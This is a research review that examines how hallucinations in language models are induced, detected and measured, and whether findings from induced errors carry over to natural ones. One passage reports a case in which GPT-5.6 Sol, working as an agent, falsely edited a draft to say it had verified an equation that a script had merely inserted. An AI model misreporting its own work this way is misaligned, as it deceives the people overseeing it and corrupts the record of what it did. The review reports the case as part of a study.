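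*HACK* seems to define this last figure incorrectly. Its stated denominator includes every question that both models know, even those they answered correctly. On TriviaQA, no model got more than 6.4% of its known questions wrong in any of the four settings, so with that denominator the similarity could not have exceeded about 0.07, which is below the lowest published value. Simhi and colleagues probably divided by the number of questions that at least one model got wrong, as they did when comparing prompt settings.

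If so, and if two models make equally many errors, each has a 17% to 28% chance of getting a question wrong when the other does. The equivalent figure for one model under two prompt settings is 45% to 64%. The overlap between models is still greater than chance would produce, so some questions are fragile for several models, but most of the fragility is specific to each model.

A list of questions that caused HK+ errors in Llama is therefore a poor test set for Gemma, and researchers have to repeat the whole procedure for each new model. But the finding may not hold equally for every method of provoking errors. Similarities were as high as 0.36 in the 2024 comparison, which included snowballing, perhaps because false examples push different models towards the same mistakes.

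### Errors made with high certainty

Many tools for detecting hallucinations rely on models being less certain when they are wrong. Simhi and colleagues looked for HK+ errors that models make with high certainty. *HACK* calls these errors certainty misalignment (CM), and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* calls them CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". Both papers use three measures of certainty.

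- **Token probability** is the probability the model gives to the first token of its answer.
- **Probability difference** is the gap between that probability and the probability of the runner-up. A token at 50% with a rival at 45% scores only 0.05.
- **Semantic entropy** measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. The researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one at 0.1, and used a second model to group answers with the same meaning. They then averaged −log p over the groups, where p is a group's probability. If every answer means the same thing, the score is 0. Two equally likely meanings give 0.69, so a lower score means more certainty.

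To decide what counts as certain, Simhi and colleagues treated hallucinations above a certainty threshold and correct answers below it as mistakes, and chose the threshold that gave the fewest mistakes. They used equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. With the real proportions, where correct answers far outnumber errors, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain.

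By this rule, CM cases made up between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, question set and measure. With token probability as the measure, the share for Mistral was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. Because HK+ errors are themselves uncommon, CM affected roughly 1% of the TriviaQA questions and 4% of the Natural Questions items that Mistral could otherwise answer correctly.

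The threshold is relative, and "high certainty" can be lower than the phrase suggests. Simhi and colleagues published these examples from Natural Questions, all following the pupil's plea for help with a school project:

| Model | Subject of the question | Original answer | Answer after the prefix | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Measure of the number of species in an area | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 |
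| Llama | Writer of the song "The Climb" | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 |
| Mistral | Random genetic change in a small population | Genetic drift | Mutation | 0.49 |
| Gemma, chat version | Actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space* | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| Llama, chat version | Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Mistral, chat version | Publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |

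The base models gave their wrong answers probabilities below one half, while the chat models gave theirs much higher probabilities. Simhi and colleagues found the same pattern more generally and concluded that certainty is a less reliable guide in models trained to follow instructions.

At least two of the six "hallucinations" are arguably correct. Species richness is the standard ecological term for the number of species in an area, and a better answer than biodiversity. Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 version of *Lost in Space*, and June Lockhart played her in the 1960s original. Six examples can't establish a rate, but correct answers marked as wrong are likely to be more common among CM cases than among other errors, because a model tends to be more certain when its answer is right. It is hard to know how much of the 9% to 43% consists of real errors unless people check a random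 sample of CM cases.

### Whether certain errors are a distinct group

Unless certainty separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, some wrong answers will count as certain at any threshold. Simhi and colleagues therefore tested whether CM cases are just noise by checking if the same questions produced them under different realistic prompts. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the Jaccard similarity between the CM cases of two prompt groups averaged 26% to 41%, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of HK+ errors of the same size. The figures were lower with semantic entropy, but CM cases still overlapped more than the random sets.

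The cases are clearly not random, but that doesn't show they are a special kind of error. If certainty is a fairly stable property of each question, the least certain errors should recur too. They did in a further comparison, between the pupil's plea and the Alice-Bob story. For base Gemma on Natural Questions, the similarity was 26.5% for the most certain errors and 23.4% for an equally large set of the least certain. The gap was 3 to 10 points for the other base models and larger for the chat models, reaching 22 points for Mistral on TriviaQA. The case for a distinct group of certain errors is therefore much stronger for chat models. Even for those models, any faulty reference answers would recur across prompts and add to the similarity.

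Simhi and colleagues also noticed that CM answers begin with shorter tokens, but don't know why. This may be because several answers can share a short first token, which would raise that token's probability without making the model certain of any one answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears with semantic entropy.

### What certainty-based tools miss

A common safeguard makes the model decline to answer when its certainty is low. Simhi and colleagues tested several versions in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and all of them let through a notable share of HK+ errors. In *HACK*, they introduced the CM-Score to measure this problem. It is the share of CM cases that a method catches. The strict version counts only cases that all three certainty measures flag, and the flexible version counts cases that at least one flags.

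Methods that used certainty did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on the CM-Score. Prompts that asked the model to reflect did worst, though Simhi and colleagues could test these only on the chat models. Probes did better and lost little on CM cases. The best method, a probe trained on errors of which 65% were CM cases, beat existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

The certainty methods fail partly because CM cases are by definition errors with high certainty, so a tool that looks for low certainty will miss many of them. The probes' success is more informative because it shows that the activations contain signs of error that these certainty scores don't capture. It is also evidence that probes detect more than low certainty.

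Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, faced the same circularity and dealt with it more directly. They asked four models each question three times, with no knowledge test and no prefix, and separated errors that repeated from errors that varied. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, for instance, a model answered "baseball" three times, but the right answer is football. A detector based on disagreement between answers naturally did badly on repeated errors. Darshan and colleagues then kept the two groups fixed and scored the full responses in other ways, by their differences in wording and in meaning. Repeated errors remained harder to detect for all four models on all three question sets, though the gap shrank from between 0.35 and 0.46 to between 0.08 and 0.29. (The scale is the chance that a detector ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct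 answer, so 0.5 is guessing.)

These results, which don't depend on neutral prefixes, support the general claim that consistent errors escape common detectors. They also fit the finding that fragility is a property of the model. Of 347 questions that two of the models both got wrong, 181 produced a repeated error in LLaDA and varying errors in Dream, while only 17 showed the reverse pattern. But the study does not replicate CM, because without a knowledge test we can't tell how many of the repeated errors were on facts the models knew.

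### How far the findings extend to newer models

Simhi and colleagues ran the experiments in *HACK* on open models from 2024 with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The largest, Gemma-2-27B, gave wrong answers with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion version, so a moderate increase in size did not remove the problem. Darshan and colleagues included two models from 2025 with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, LLaDA and Dream, which produce text by filling in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

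Larger and newer models may know more of these facts securely, which would leave fewer fragile questions. The answer format also matters, because Simhi and colleagues allowed at most ten tokens, which left a model no room to reason or check itself first. Researchers could repeat the knowledge test and the prefixes on a commercial model through its public interface, with and without written reasoning. Only the developers of a closed model could repeat the steering and probe experiments, because these require access to the model's activations.

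## How do hallucinations arise in real use?

To study natural hallucinations, researchers have to find errors that nobody deliberately induced. Ren and colleagues looked for them in real conversations between people and chatbots. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with two questions and two responses. Of the 800 responses, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination.

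The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so this rate describes chatbots from that period. They involve 25 models, but nearly half come from Vicuna-13B, an early open model, and only 1.25% from GPT-4. The kinds of error are more useful than the rate, because people still ask chatbots to do sums, explain things and supply facts.

### Errors in real conversations

Ren and colleagues found that 157 of the hallucinations contradict known facts, 85 conflict with the user's input, and 9 conflict with the model's own text. A response can conflict with the input without stating anything false. For example, when one user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug and its effects. The description looks accurate, but the annotators counted it as a hallucination because it did not answer the question. Counting only the 157 factual errors lowers the rate to 19.6%.

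The hallucination rate was 60% both for mathematics and numbers and for dates, times and calendars. It was 36% for medical questions, 32% for geography and zero for jokes. These figures are rough because the 400 conversations covered 24 topics, an average of about 17 conversations per topic.

Three annotators with computing degrees, drawn from the research team and its professional contacts, checked the responses. All three labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. Ren and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination as moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When one annotator marked a response as hallucinated, another agreed about 74% of the time on average. A single annotator then labelled the other 200 conversations, so half of the dataset depends on one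 person's judgement in a task where trained people often disagreed.

AuthenHallu also covers only a narrow part of real use. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and removed any that were toxic, contained redacted names, or had questions shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. These filters reduced the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M to about 48,000. They then grouped the conversations by topic and excluded groups about writing stories or code, which are hard to judge objectively. From the remaining 25,600, they chose those closest to the centre of each topic, which favours typical requests.

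These choices made the annotation manageable, but they left out single questions, long conversations and programming. Removing redacted names probably also excluded many questions about particular people, about whom models might be especially prone to make things up. The 31.4% rate therefore applies to short, fairly ordinary English chats with the models of 2023, and the rate for all use at the time could have been higher or lower.

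### Errors about supplied documents

Many applications give the model documents to work from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 such responses from six models released in 2023. The models answered everyday questions using three passages for each, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and reviews. The researchers chose the inputs and wrote the prompts, so these are not records of real use. But they kept the prompts plain and did not try to cause errors, so the hallucinations are much closer to natural ones than those produced by asking for a false answer.

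Overall, 43.1% of the responses contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 29.1% for question answering, about 30% for news summaries and 68.6% for business descriptions. It varied even more by model. GPT-4 hallucinated in 13.7% of its responses and Mistral-7B's chat version in 65.9%.

Two annotators checked each response against the source. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination, and 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. Niu and colleagues counted any statement missing from the source as a hallucination, even if it might be true. For example, the annotators marked a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards if the data did not mention credit cards. The 43.1% is therefore the share of responses with an unsupported statement, and the share containing something false must be lower.

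Longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations. In question answering and summaries, they were also more likely to come near the end. *HACK* cannot show either pattern because its base models write at most five tokens.

### Health questions from the public

The hallucinations in *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) are synthetic, although the paper describes the dataset as a study of hallucinations in responses to real healthcare queries. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each question with its correct answer and, for most questions, told it to write a plausible but incorrect answer. Medical experts wrote 1,141 of the 2,077 questions, and the other 936 came from the public. MEDHALU therefore provides no evidence about how often patients receive false answers.

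It is more useful as evidence about how hard such answers are to check. One part of the dataset has 246 questions, averaging 42 words each, that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. In one, an airport worker with shingles asks when it is safe to return to work. The expert-written questions are much tidier and average 8 words, such as "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?"

Agarwal and colleagues asked 30 people with medical degrees and 30 without to find the hallucinations in a sample of 500 answers. They scored the results with macro-F1, which averages performance on hallucinated and clean answers and equals 1 if every judgement is right. The medical group scored 0.79 on the expert-written questions and 0.57 on the questions sent to the library, while the other group's score fell from 0.65 to 0.47. The sample probably included only about 60 of the library questions, so the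 size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop suggests that errors in answers to real questions can be hard to recognise even for people with relevant training, so human labels on natural hallucinations may be less reliable.

### Measurements on production traffic

For newer models, some of the most relevant figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used another model with web access to check the responses for factual errors, and measured both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error. When GPT-5.2 Thinking could browse the web, its hallucination rate was below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events.

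OpenAI gives the overall rates only in charts, and secondary accounts of them differ. Aigazine reports rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, gives an average of 10.9% and says the rate is lower with browsing, so the 5.8% may be the same model's rate with web access and the 10.9% its rate without.

In 2026, OpenAI often tested new models on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It published results in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and in a July system card for GPT-5.6, where it also began to count how often a model repeats the exact error a user had flagged. An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), adds one set of prompts that represents ChatGPT conversations involving many facts and another set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The table also includes a result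 for GPT-5.5 Instant from SiliconANGLE (2026) and one from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Date | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Flagged by users | Claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's; responses with an error 3% less frequent |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccuracies, apparently compared with GPT-5.3 Instant |
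| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Flagged by users | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5; significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated for ChatGPT | August 2026 | Flagged, fact-heavy and high-stakes | Error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Flagged by users | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol; significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |

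GPT-5.5's error rate per claim and its error rate per response barely agree, which OpenAI explains by saying that the model makes more factual claims per response. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong and each response contains ten claims, about 40% of responses will contain an error. If the share of wrong claims then falls by 23% but responses grow to thirteen claims, about 40% of responses will still contain an error. Users may therefore see errors just as often, even though each claim is more reliable.

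OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Users flag only the errors they notice, so these conversations probably contain too few of the convincing falsehoods that people believe. Testing on them may also make new models look more accurate than they are. Different models tend to fail on different questions, at least in *HACK*, so a new model could do better on an old model's failures without being more accurate in general. This bias matters most for the count of repeated errors.

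OpenAI does not report alongside these results how often its automatic grader agrees with people. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card does not always explain the evaluations properly.

OpenAI's deployment simulation method comes closer to measuring ordinary use. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model write a new version of the last reply, and uses an automatic judge to label the result. In the July card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but reports that the judge is less precise for this category. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic, its estimates for the behaviours it tracks were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that removing identifying details may also produce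 false positives for fabricated facts, perhaps because true statements no longer match the altered conversation.

### Circumstances in which errors arise

These sources show where errors are common but include few experiments, so "trigger" here mostly means a circumstance that occurs alongside errors and plausibly contributes to them.

Calculation is one of the clearest sources of hallucination in real use. A user in AuthenHallu asked for the price of a bat if a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The model correctly wrote x + 0.20 + x = 1.20, then wrongly simplified it to 2.20 − x = 0. The right answer is 50 cents. The question is a variation on a famous puzzle, so the user may have been testing the model.

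Some errors probably come from missing or outdated knowledge. According to Futurism's *Lie With A Smile*, a Reddit user shared a conversation log in which a chatbot gave badly wrong GDP figures for several countries. Futurism quotes OpenAI's general explanation that most evaluations reward a model for guessing over admitting uncertainty. This would explain why a model gives a figure at all, but the log does not show whether the chatbot had learned the correct figures.

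Supplied documents prevent some of these errors and introduce others. In one example from RAGTruth, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. One of the six models merged the two ranges and wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. Some models also treated an empty field in the business data as a "no", so they might report that a bar has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field was blank.

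A strict answer format can make such gaps worse. In a test described in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers more often than earlier models, partly because some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer". The test was staged, but people and programs do send such instructions. The instruction contains no falsehood and favours no particular number, so it meets the definition of neutral wording. The worked example and token limit in *HACK* similarly leave a model little room to decline to answer.

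The evidence on false premises is weaker. Users do build mistakes into their questions, and models often answer as if the mistakes were true. Researchers showed this by asking models to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. However, AuthenHallu has no category for questions with false premises, so it does not show how many natural errors begin this way.

Long conversations are also hard to assess, because AuthenHallu's conversations stop at two exchanges. The nearest example comes from OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. The model edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. When challenged, it found that the script had simply inserted the known result. OpenAI treats the case as misaligned behaviour, because its monitor concluded that the model knew the statement was untrue. It urges users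 to supervise coding agents, particularly on long tasks, but does not report how long this task had lasted.

### Natural and induced cases compared

The natural cases differ from those in *HACK* in almost every respect. Most of the differences, however, come from how researchers designed the studies.

| | *HACK*-style cases | Cases from real or similar use | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
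| Trigger | A prefix chosen by researchers, with fewer worked examples than in the knowledge test | Usually unknown; errors are common in calculation, dates and descriptions of data | Design |
| Task | Factual questions with short, settled answers | Open-ended requests in AuthenHallu; work from supplied documents in RAGTruth | Design |
| Answer length | At most 5 tokens, or 10 for chat models | 134 tokens on average in AuthenHallu | A limit in *HACK*; measured in AuthenHallu |
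| Number of turns | One question | Two exchanges in AuthenHallu; any number in ordinary use | Design |
| Whether the model knew the answer | Yes for HK+ and no for HK−, judging by six test answers | Unknown | Measured only in *HACK* |
| How truth is judged | A program looks for the reference answer | People in AuthenHallu and RAGTruth; a model with web access at OpenAI | Design |
| Type of model | Open base and chat models from 2024, with 7 to 27 billion parameters | Mostly small open chat models from 2023 in AuthenHallu; commercial models at OpenAI | Choice of models |

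Comparing the error rates directly can be misleading. *HACK* has rates of 3% to 14%, far below AuthenHallu's 31.4%, but an answer in *HACK* makes one claim and a response in AuthenHallu may make many. If a typical response contains five to ten claims and errors occur independently, an error rate of about 4% to 7% per claim would produce 31.4%. Because *HACK*'s rates cover only questions the model knew, the overlap with its range is little evidence that the two datasets have similar error rates per claim.

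AuthenHallu measures error types, and 37% of its hallucinations conflict with the user's input or the model's own text rather than with known facts. But a five-token answer has almost no room for self-contradiction, and the scoring in *HACK* does not separate irrelevant answers from false ones. The 37% figure therefore does not show that a neutral prefix produces different types of error from ordinary use when the task is the same.

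The largest gap in the natural data is that it doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Without a knowledge test, we can't tell how many of AuthenHallu's 157 factual errors resemble HK+. At least one looks similar, because the model's response contained the information it needed. A user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains when lifted to that height. The model began with "No", then gave the same formula for both energies, and still concluded that they differ.

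Other natural errors do not fit the HK+ and HK− labels well. The ultrasound dates were in the supplied passage, so it hardly matters whether the model had learned them in training. In the bat-and-ball problem, the model set up the equation correctly but got the algebra wrong, which is more a lapse in skill than in factual knowledge. The labels in *HACK* suit real use that resembles a quiz, and no one has measured how much of it does.

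### Harmless openings in real use

Natural and induced cases also overlap, because real users write harmless openings too. In the WildChat search described earlier, some people asked for help with maths before giving their question. The amphetamine question in AuthenHallu begins "As a good person", which contains no false information about the drug, though the user may have hoped to avoid a refusal. Questions in AuthenHallu average 20 tokens, so few can contain a prefix as long as the hundred-word Alice-Bob story, but "Please help me with the next questions!" is short enough to fit.

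In deployed chatbots, a user's question also normally follows text that the user never sees. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI mentions a standard developer prompt that is present in all of its own products, so even a question typed alone into ChatGPT reaches the model with other text before it. These standing instructions differ from the prefixes in *HACK*. Developers can also test and train their models with the instructions, which may make the models less sensitive to them.

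Researchers could estimate the overlap between induced and natural hallucinations from logged factual questions that have a clear answer and begin with a harmless opening. They would put each question to the same model several times with the opening and several times without it. If the model is usually wrong with the opening and right without it, any error in the logged answer occurred naturally, and a neutral prefix probably contributed to it.

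## Do findings from induced hallucinations hold for natural ones?

Simhi and colleagues list as a limitation that natural hallucinations "may be caused by different triggers and have different properties". They respond that their prefixes are neutral and that annotators checked some of them. Both points concern the trigger, and neither is evidence about the properties of the errors, such as how certain the model is or what its activations look like.

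The two risks are separate, because different triggers can cause the same failure. Suppose a model only weakly associates Greenland with the polar bear. An instruction to be accurate might make it answer "Arctic fox" instead, but so might a typo in the question or an earlier exchange about foxes. In each case the failure would be poor recall of the same fact, and a probe that detects it after one trigger might well detect it after the others.

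Similar triggers can also cause different kinds of failure. For example, a user could write "Please help me with the next questions!", a prefix from *HACK*, before the bat-and-ball problem, and the model could set up the equation correctly but get the algebra wrong. There is no obvious reason why a steering vector computed from failures to recall facts would correct this calculation error.

### Four kinds of transfer

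A finding transfers if it holds for errors other than the ones researchers studied. Findings about error rates, detectors, mechanisms and fixes could each transfer without the others.

Error rates depend mainly on triggers. To convert the 3% to 14% in *HACK* into a rate for ordinary use, researchers would need to know how often people write prompts with a similar effect and how often they ask about facts the model holds weakly. Researchers could not work out these frequencies from the errors themselves, no matter how similar induced and natural errors were.

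A detector trained on induced hallucinations will transfer to natural ones if they leave the traces it learned to recognise, even if their causes differ. Two quite different failures can both leave a model uncertain, for example. Transfer is therefore only weak evidence for the stronger claim that induced and natural hallucinations share a mechanism.

Rewording a prompt helps only if the prompt caused the error, while steering could in principle correct the same failure whatever triggered it. But even a fix that works equally well on induced and natural errors may be worth using on only one kind, because its value depends on the error rate. After the truthful prefixes, only about 5% of Llama's TriviaQA answers were wrong, so steering would spoil far more answers than it repaired. At the same success rates, it would repair more than it spoiled only if at least 21% were wrong.

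### Probes trained on edited text

In an early comparison, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect hallucinations from the activations of Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. The model summarised news articles, continued a conversation using a given fact, or described a restaurant from a list of attributes. They counted anything that the supplied material did not support as a hallucination.

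CH-Wang and colleagues collected errors in two ways. For the "organic" set, Llama wrote responses and three annotators marked the unsupported words in each. The synthetic set began with text written by people. For summaries, the errors came from an existing collection in which people had edited reference summaries to make them false. For the other two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues left the response alone and changed the source, for instance by removing the attribute "pub" so that a description of a pub became unsupported. They then ran the synthetic set through Llama to obtain activations.

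The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hallucinated responses that a probe flags with the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on organic errors | Tested on synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Organic | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| News summaries | Synthetic | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | Organic | 0.94 | 0.90 |
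| Conversation | Synthetic | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant descriptions | Organic | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Restaurant descriptions | Synthetic | 0.71 | 0.99 |

On organic errors, probes trained on synthetic errors had F1 scores 0.09 to 0.19 lower than probes trained on organic errors. This loss is more serious than it looks, because a high F1 is easy to get when errors are common. About 70% of the organic conversation responses contained a hallucination, so a detector that flagged every response would score about 0.82. CH-Wang and colleagues also report that a random guesser tuned to do as well as possible scores 0.43 for summaries, 0.79 for conversation and 0.71 for restaurants. Compared with that baseline, training on synthetic errors helped for summaries, barely helped for conversation and didn't help for restaurants.

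In the opposite direction, probes trained on the model's own errors did well on conversation and restaurants, catching synthetic errors nearly as well as organic ones, or better. On summaries, the probe scored only 0.17. If at least half of its alarms were right, it caught only about one synthetic error in ten. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the annotators of the two summary sets followed different instructions.

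Llama wrote the organic responses, but CH-Wang and colleagues chose the number of worked examples in each prompt (none, two or nine) to get a good mix of hallucinated and supported responses. They also had the model choose at random between its two most probable tokens. By Belikova and Rykov's definitions, this makes the organic set at least partly semi-natural, so the table is not a comparison of induced and natural errors. The experiment is better evidence that a model's own errors differ from edited text than that arranged conditions distort a model's errors.

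CH-Wang and colleagues passed the 13-billion-parameter model's responses through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, which had not made the errors, and trained probes on those two models' activations. The probes detected the hallucinations about equally well. They were therefore detecting something available to any model reading the text, such as a mismatch between response and source, and not necessarily a trace of the process that went wrong. Probes trained on the neutral-prefix errors may have the same weakness, so their success does not establish that two sets of errors have a common cause.

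### Translations from a disturbed model

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing semi-natural errors against natural ones in *HalOmi*. They studied a 600-million-parameter translation model from Meta in 18 translation directions, and had professional translators mark content that was unrelated to the original sentence. For comparison, they also made the model hallucinate more. They reduced the output of the layers that connect the translation to the source sentence to 0.3 times its normal value, so the source had less influence on the translation.

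They call the resulting errors artificial, but the model still produced them itself while translating. The errors fit the definition of semi-natural, although disturbing a model's internal workings is a much cruder intervention than adding a polite sentence.

Dale and colleagues then compared eight ways of detecting hallucinations. They scored each method by the share of pairs of translations it put in the right order of severity, so 0.5 is chance. On the full data, the methods ranked differently for natural and disturbed translations. Seq-Logprob, which uses the probability the model gave to its own translation, came first on natural translations (0.79) but fourth on disturbed ones (0.72). ALTI, which estimates how much the translation depended on the source, rose from fifth (0.74) to first (0.83). They conclude that findings from disturbed models probably will not transfer to natural errors.

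Their own follow-up gives a milder picture. They repeated the comparison on subsets with equal numbers of each type of error, from the same sources and translation directions:

| Method | What it measures | Natural | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | Probability the model gave its translation | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LaBSE | Similarity of meaning, judged by a separate model | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ALTI | How much the translation depended on the source | 0.77 | 0.83 |
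| LASER | Similarity of meaning, judged by another model | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| COMET-QE | Estimated quality of the translation | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| XNLI | Whether source and translation imply each other | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ALTI, reversed | How much of the source the model used | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Attn-OT | How unusual the model's attention pattern is | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Here the methods rank in the same order in both columns, except that ALTI and Seq-Logprob swap places. LaBSE and ALTI tied for first on disturbed translations. On natural ones, LaBSE was again joint best, ALTI was only slightly worse, and the weakest methods were the same. The warning is more convincing for omissions, where a translation leaves something out. The best method on natural omissions scored 0.76 on those but only 0.61 on disturbed ones.

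The design may also explain the swap. ALTI is meant to detect detachment from the source, which is what Dale and colleagues had created. They also set the strength of the disturbance so that the average Seq-Logprob matched that of reference translations, which may have put Seq-Logprob at a disadvantage. To find enough errors for the natural set, they deliberately included translations that several of these methods had scored worst, so that set probably favours errors the methods can find.

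ALTI's advantage illustrates how a detector can look good on induced errors because it recognises what the researchers did to induce them. Neutral-prefix probes cannot do this simply by detecting the prefix, because the correct answers in their training data also follow one. They could still specialise in the kind of error that prefixes induce.

Both of these studies are old, and their models are far weaker than current ones. Belikova and Rykov reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from their survey of newer datasets, warning that good performance on synthetic errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. They based this warning on how researchers build the datasets, and did not test it by training a detector on one kind of error and running it on the other.

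They did run an experiment on scoring, using a collection in which several people had marked the hallucinated words in the same responses. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's. Under a rule that requires exactly the same words, the average score was 0.288 against the words most of the others had marked and 0.071 against all the words any of them had marked. Under a rule that also accepts a shorter phrase inside a marked passage, the corresponding scores were 0.410 and 0.750. The marks being scored were the same each time, so the differences came only from the rule and the choice of reference. If annotators mark longer passages for natural errors than researchers insert when creating synthetic ones, a comparison between the two datasets may make a detector seem to fail or succeed for that reason alone.

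### Rare errors and false alarms

More recent results are more encouraging about transfer. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a claim in a scientific peer review that the reviewed paper contradicts or does not support. They had a language model insert hallucinations into human-written reviews and trained detectors on the results. Two experts then checked 1,161 real reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations.

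The best detector trained on inserted errors caught all 20 reviews that contained a real error, but it also wrongly flagged 252 of the other 1,141 (22.1%). Of the 272 reviews it flagged, 7.4% contained a real error, so an editor would have to check between 13 and 14 flagged reviews to find each one.

Most of the detector's alarms were false because only 1.7% of the real reviews contained an error, so even a modest share of the clean reviews greatly outnumbered the faulty ones. If half of the reviews had contained an error, about 82% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct. Lin and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first screen, which would spare people from reading 77% of the reviews. They also checked 200 consecutive alarms on a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed a similarly low share, 11 (5.5%).

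They also tested models without any training on the inserted errors, which makes it possible to see how much that training contributed:

| Detector | Trained on inserted errors | Real errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
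| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

Training helped both Qwen models, which are made by Alibaba. With training, the larger one raised 85 fewer false alarms and caught one more real error. The extra catch means little, since a detector that catches 20 out of 20 errors could easily have a true catch rate as low as 83%. The drop in false alarms is solid evidence that something learned from inserted errors carries over to natural ones. But the larger model already caught 19 of the 20 errors before training, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, missed three errors and raised three false alarms.

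The false-alarm rate also seems to have been higher on real reviews, at 22%. On inserted errors from the same conference, a detector trained in the same way caught 85% of faulty reviews, and its other scores imply false alarms on about 13% of clean ones. Some of the extra alarms on real reviews came from reviewers who had accurately quoted an exaggerated claim in the paper. Training on inserted errors would not teach a detector to tell such quotations from reviewers' own errors. Other alarms may have flagged real errors that the two experts missed.

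These errors occurred naturally, but people made them, not a language model. One reviewer, for instance, wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3, when the paper said Phi-2. The detector could also compare the review with passages from the paper, which is a different task from judging a five-token answer by a model's activations. The arithmetic still applies to *HACK*, where Simhi and colleagues train and test their probes on roughly equal numbers of errors and correct answers. If a probe catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers, then 80% of the answers it flags in such balanced data are errors. When only 5% of answers are wrong, that share falls to about 17%, even if the probe transfers perfectly.

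### False news and writing style

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, report even better transfer and an unusually thorough check on why it happened. They had language models rewrite news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh to contain false or distorted claims, and trained text classifiers to tell the rewrites from the originals. The classifiers received each article without a source to compare it with.

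The test on real data used 290 false stories that a Kazakhstani fact-checking organisation had debunked, each in Russian and Kazakh, and 290 truthful articles in each language. On the written versions, the classifiers had macro-F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them, ReMBERT, scored slightly higher on the real Russian stories (0.819), which it hadn't been trained for, than on synthetic ones (0.786).

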